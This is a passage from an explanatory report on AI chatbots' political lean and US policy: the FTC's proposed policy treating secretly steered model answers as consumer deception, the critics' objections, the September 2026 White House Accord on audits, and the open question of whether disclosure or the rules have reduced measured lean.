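2. Consumers therefore expect the most accurate answers that the technology can reasonably provide.
3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards another goal, without making this clear, defeats that expectation.
4. The company is then probably deceiving consumers, whatever its motive.

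One FTC example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". The FTC also mentions steering a model in response to public pressure or to promote the developer's own policy views. Ordinary mistakes, including hallucinations (false statements that a model produces unintentionally), would not count as deception on their own.

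A company could avoid the problem by telling consumers about its other goals. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the notice has to be prominent enough to change what people expect, so a line in the terms of service isn't enough. Steptoe notes that the FTC gives little guidance on what would be.

An executive order of December 2025 told the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI answers, and part of the agency's proposal does so. The FTC singles out Colorado's AI law, which can make companies liable for discriminatory results when customers use their systems. In the FTC's view, a company that steers its model to comply with such a law might deceive consumers, and federal law could then override the state's requirement. Courts would have to decide whether that argument is valid.

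No final version was known to have been published by early December 2026. Even a final policy statement would not be a regulation. Another law firm, BCLP, says policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The statement would indicate which cases the FTC might bring, but the FTC would still have to prove deception in each one.

The proposal might also do little to reduce lean even if the FTC adopted it and courts accepted it. It doesn't cover unintentional lean, and a company could keep intentional lean by disclosing it clearly enough.

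### Objections and replies

Critics of the FTC's proposal doubt that an "accurate" model exists before a company steers it. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what accuracy means. A developer must choose the training text and decide which answers to reward, so there is no neutral original to compare the finished model with.

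The FTC's best reply is that it can compare the product with what the company promised, so it doesn't need an untouched model as a baseline. If a company advertised an objective assistant and secretly instructed it to favour one party, the contradiction would be clear without any theory of how models work. This reply is much weaker when a company has made no specific promise. Consumers may expect an accurate date for a battle, but an answer to whether the death penalty is just can't be accurate in the same way.

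The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents low-income consumers, objects to the idea that reducing discrimination makes a model less accurate. Its *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to correct bias as ideological. A lending model that wrongly rates reliable borrowers from one group as risky becomes more accurate when its developer fixes the error. The FTC could answer that it is concerned with corrections that distort the facts, but it would need a way to distinguish those from corrections that fix errors.

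Free speech is a harder problem for government rules. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) cites two Supreme Court cases. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Court gave video games full constitutional protection because free speech rights don't change when a new medium appears. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, it treated social media companies' choices about which posts to display as expressive activity and rejected the idea that a state may alter private speech to improve its ideological balance. If choosing what a chatbot writes is also expressive activity, the government can't require the chatbot to be politically balanced.

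The Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising, so the government can still punish a company for false advertising claims about its chatbot. It is also uncertain whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do.

Techdirt also complains that the FTC doesn't identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't defeat the FTC's legal argument. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group that also commented on the proposal, notes that the FTC doesn't have to prove that a particular person was deceived. The agency must still show a material misstatement or omission that was likely to mislead reasonable customers.

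Others object to giving the government a say in what is true. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" and urge the FTC to withdraw the statement. Political control of the agency adds to this concern. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the final policy would advance President Trump's goal of expanding American dominance in AI. A later administration could use the same theory against a chatbot that played down climate change or racism.

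Supporters of government action can point to how much people rely on chatbots. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that AI systems' integrity is a consumer protection issue because people use them for legal, financial and medical guidance. The FTC could respond to that concern and avoid most disputes about truth by acting only when a company's internal instructions contradicted its public statements. This policy would catch secret partisan instructions but miss most of the lean that researchers have measured.

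It would also give companies a reason to disclose less, because a detailed specification would contain many promises for the FTC to check, and a company that said almost nothing would be harder to prosecute. Making specifications mandatory would weaken this incentive, although companies could still write vague ones.

The free speech objection is weaker against federal purchasing rules. A government agency may decide what kind of writing assistant it wants for its own employees, much as it may tell a contractor what to put in a leaflet. Officials would still judge what counts as ideological, and a vendor might change its public model to keep a contract. But unlike consumer protection law, the purchasing rules apply only to vendors that choose to sell to the government.

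### The White House Accord

Outside audits might avoid some of these problems, since neither the government nor the developer would do the checking. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

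The accord covers the safety of the most advanced models, and nothing published about it indicates that its outside audits will check for political neutrality. An auditor could approve a company's safety controls without testing how its chatbot answers political questions.

The audits might not be demanding in any case. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the arrangements for outside assessments and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but her question would also apply to audits of political lean.

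### Whether disclosure or the rules have reduced lean

No known published study has isolated the effect of disclosure, the executive order or the FTC's proposal on measured lean. The Grok test comes closest, but it compared versions of a chatbot whose prompts xAI was already publishing. It therefore measured the effect of changing the model and its instructions, and can't show whether Grok would have leaned more or less if xAI had kept the prompts secret.

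The timing of other changes also doesn't show whether the rules work. OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests within four months of the executive order and have since reported better scores, but Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed for more than a year before the order. In June 2026, three months after the agencies' deadline, the Washington Post still found a strong left lean in GPT-5.5. The Post did not test the versions that federal employees use, so its finding doesn't show that the purchasing rules failed.

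Researchers could learn more by giving the same political questions to the government and public versions of a model, before and after the vendor accepted a contract with a neutrality clause. If only the government version moved towards the centre, the clause would be a likely cause. If both moved, researchers would also need to test models from companies without such contracts, since the whole industry might have changed. The Energy Department could supply some of the data, because its contractors must recheck their systems every year. But its clause requires contractors to share a summary of the results only with the contracting officer, and only on request.
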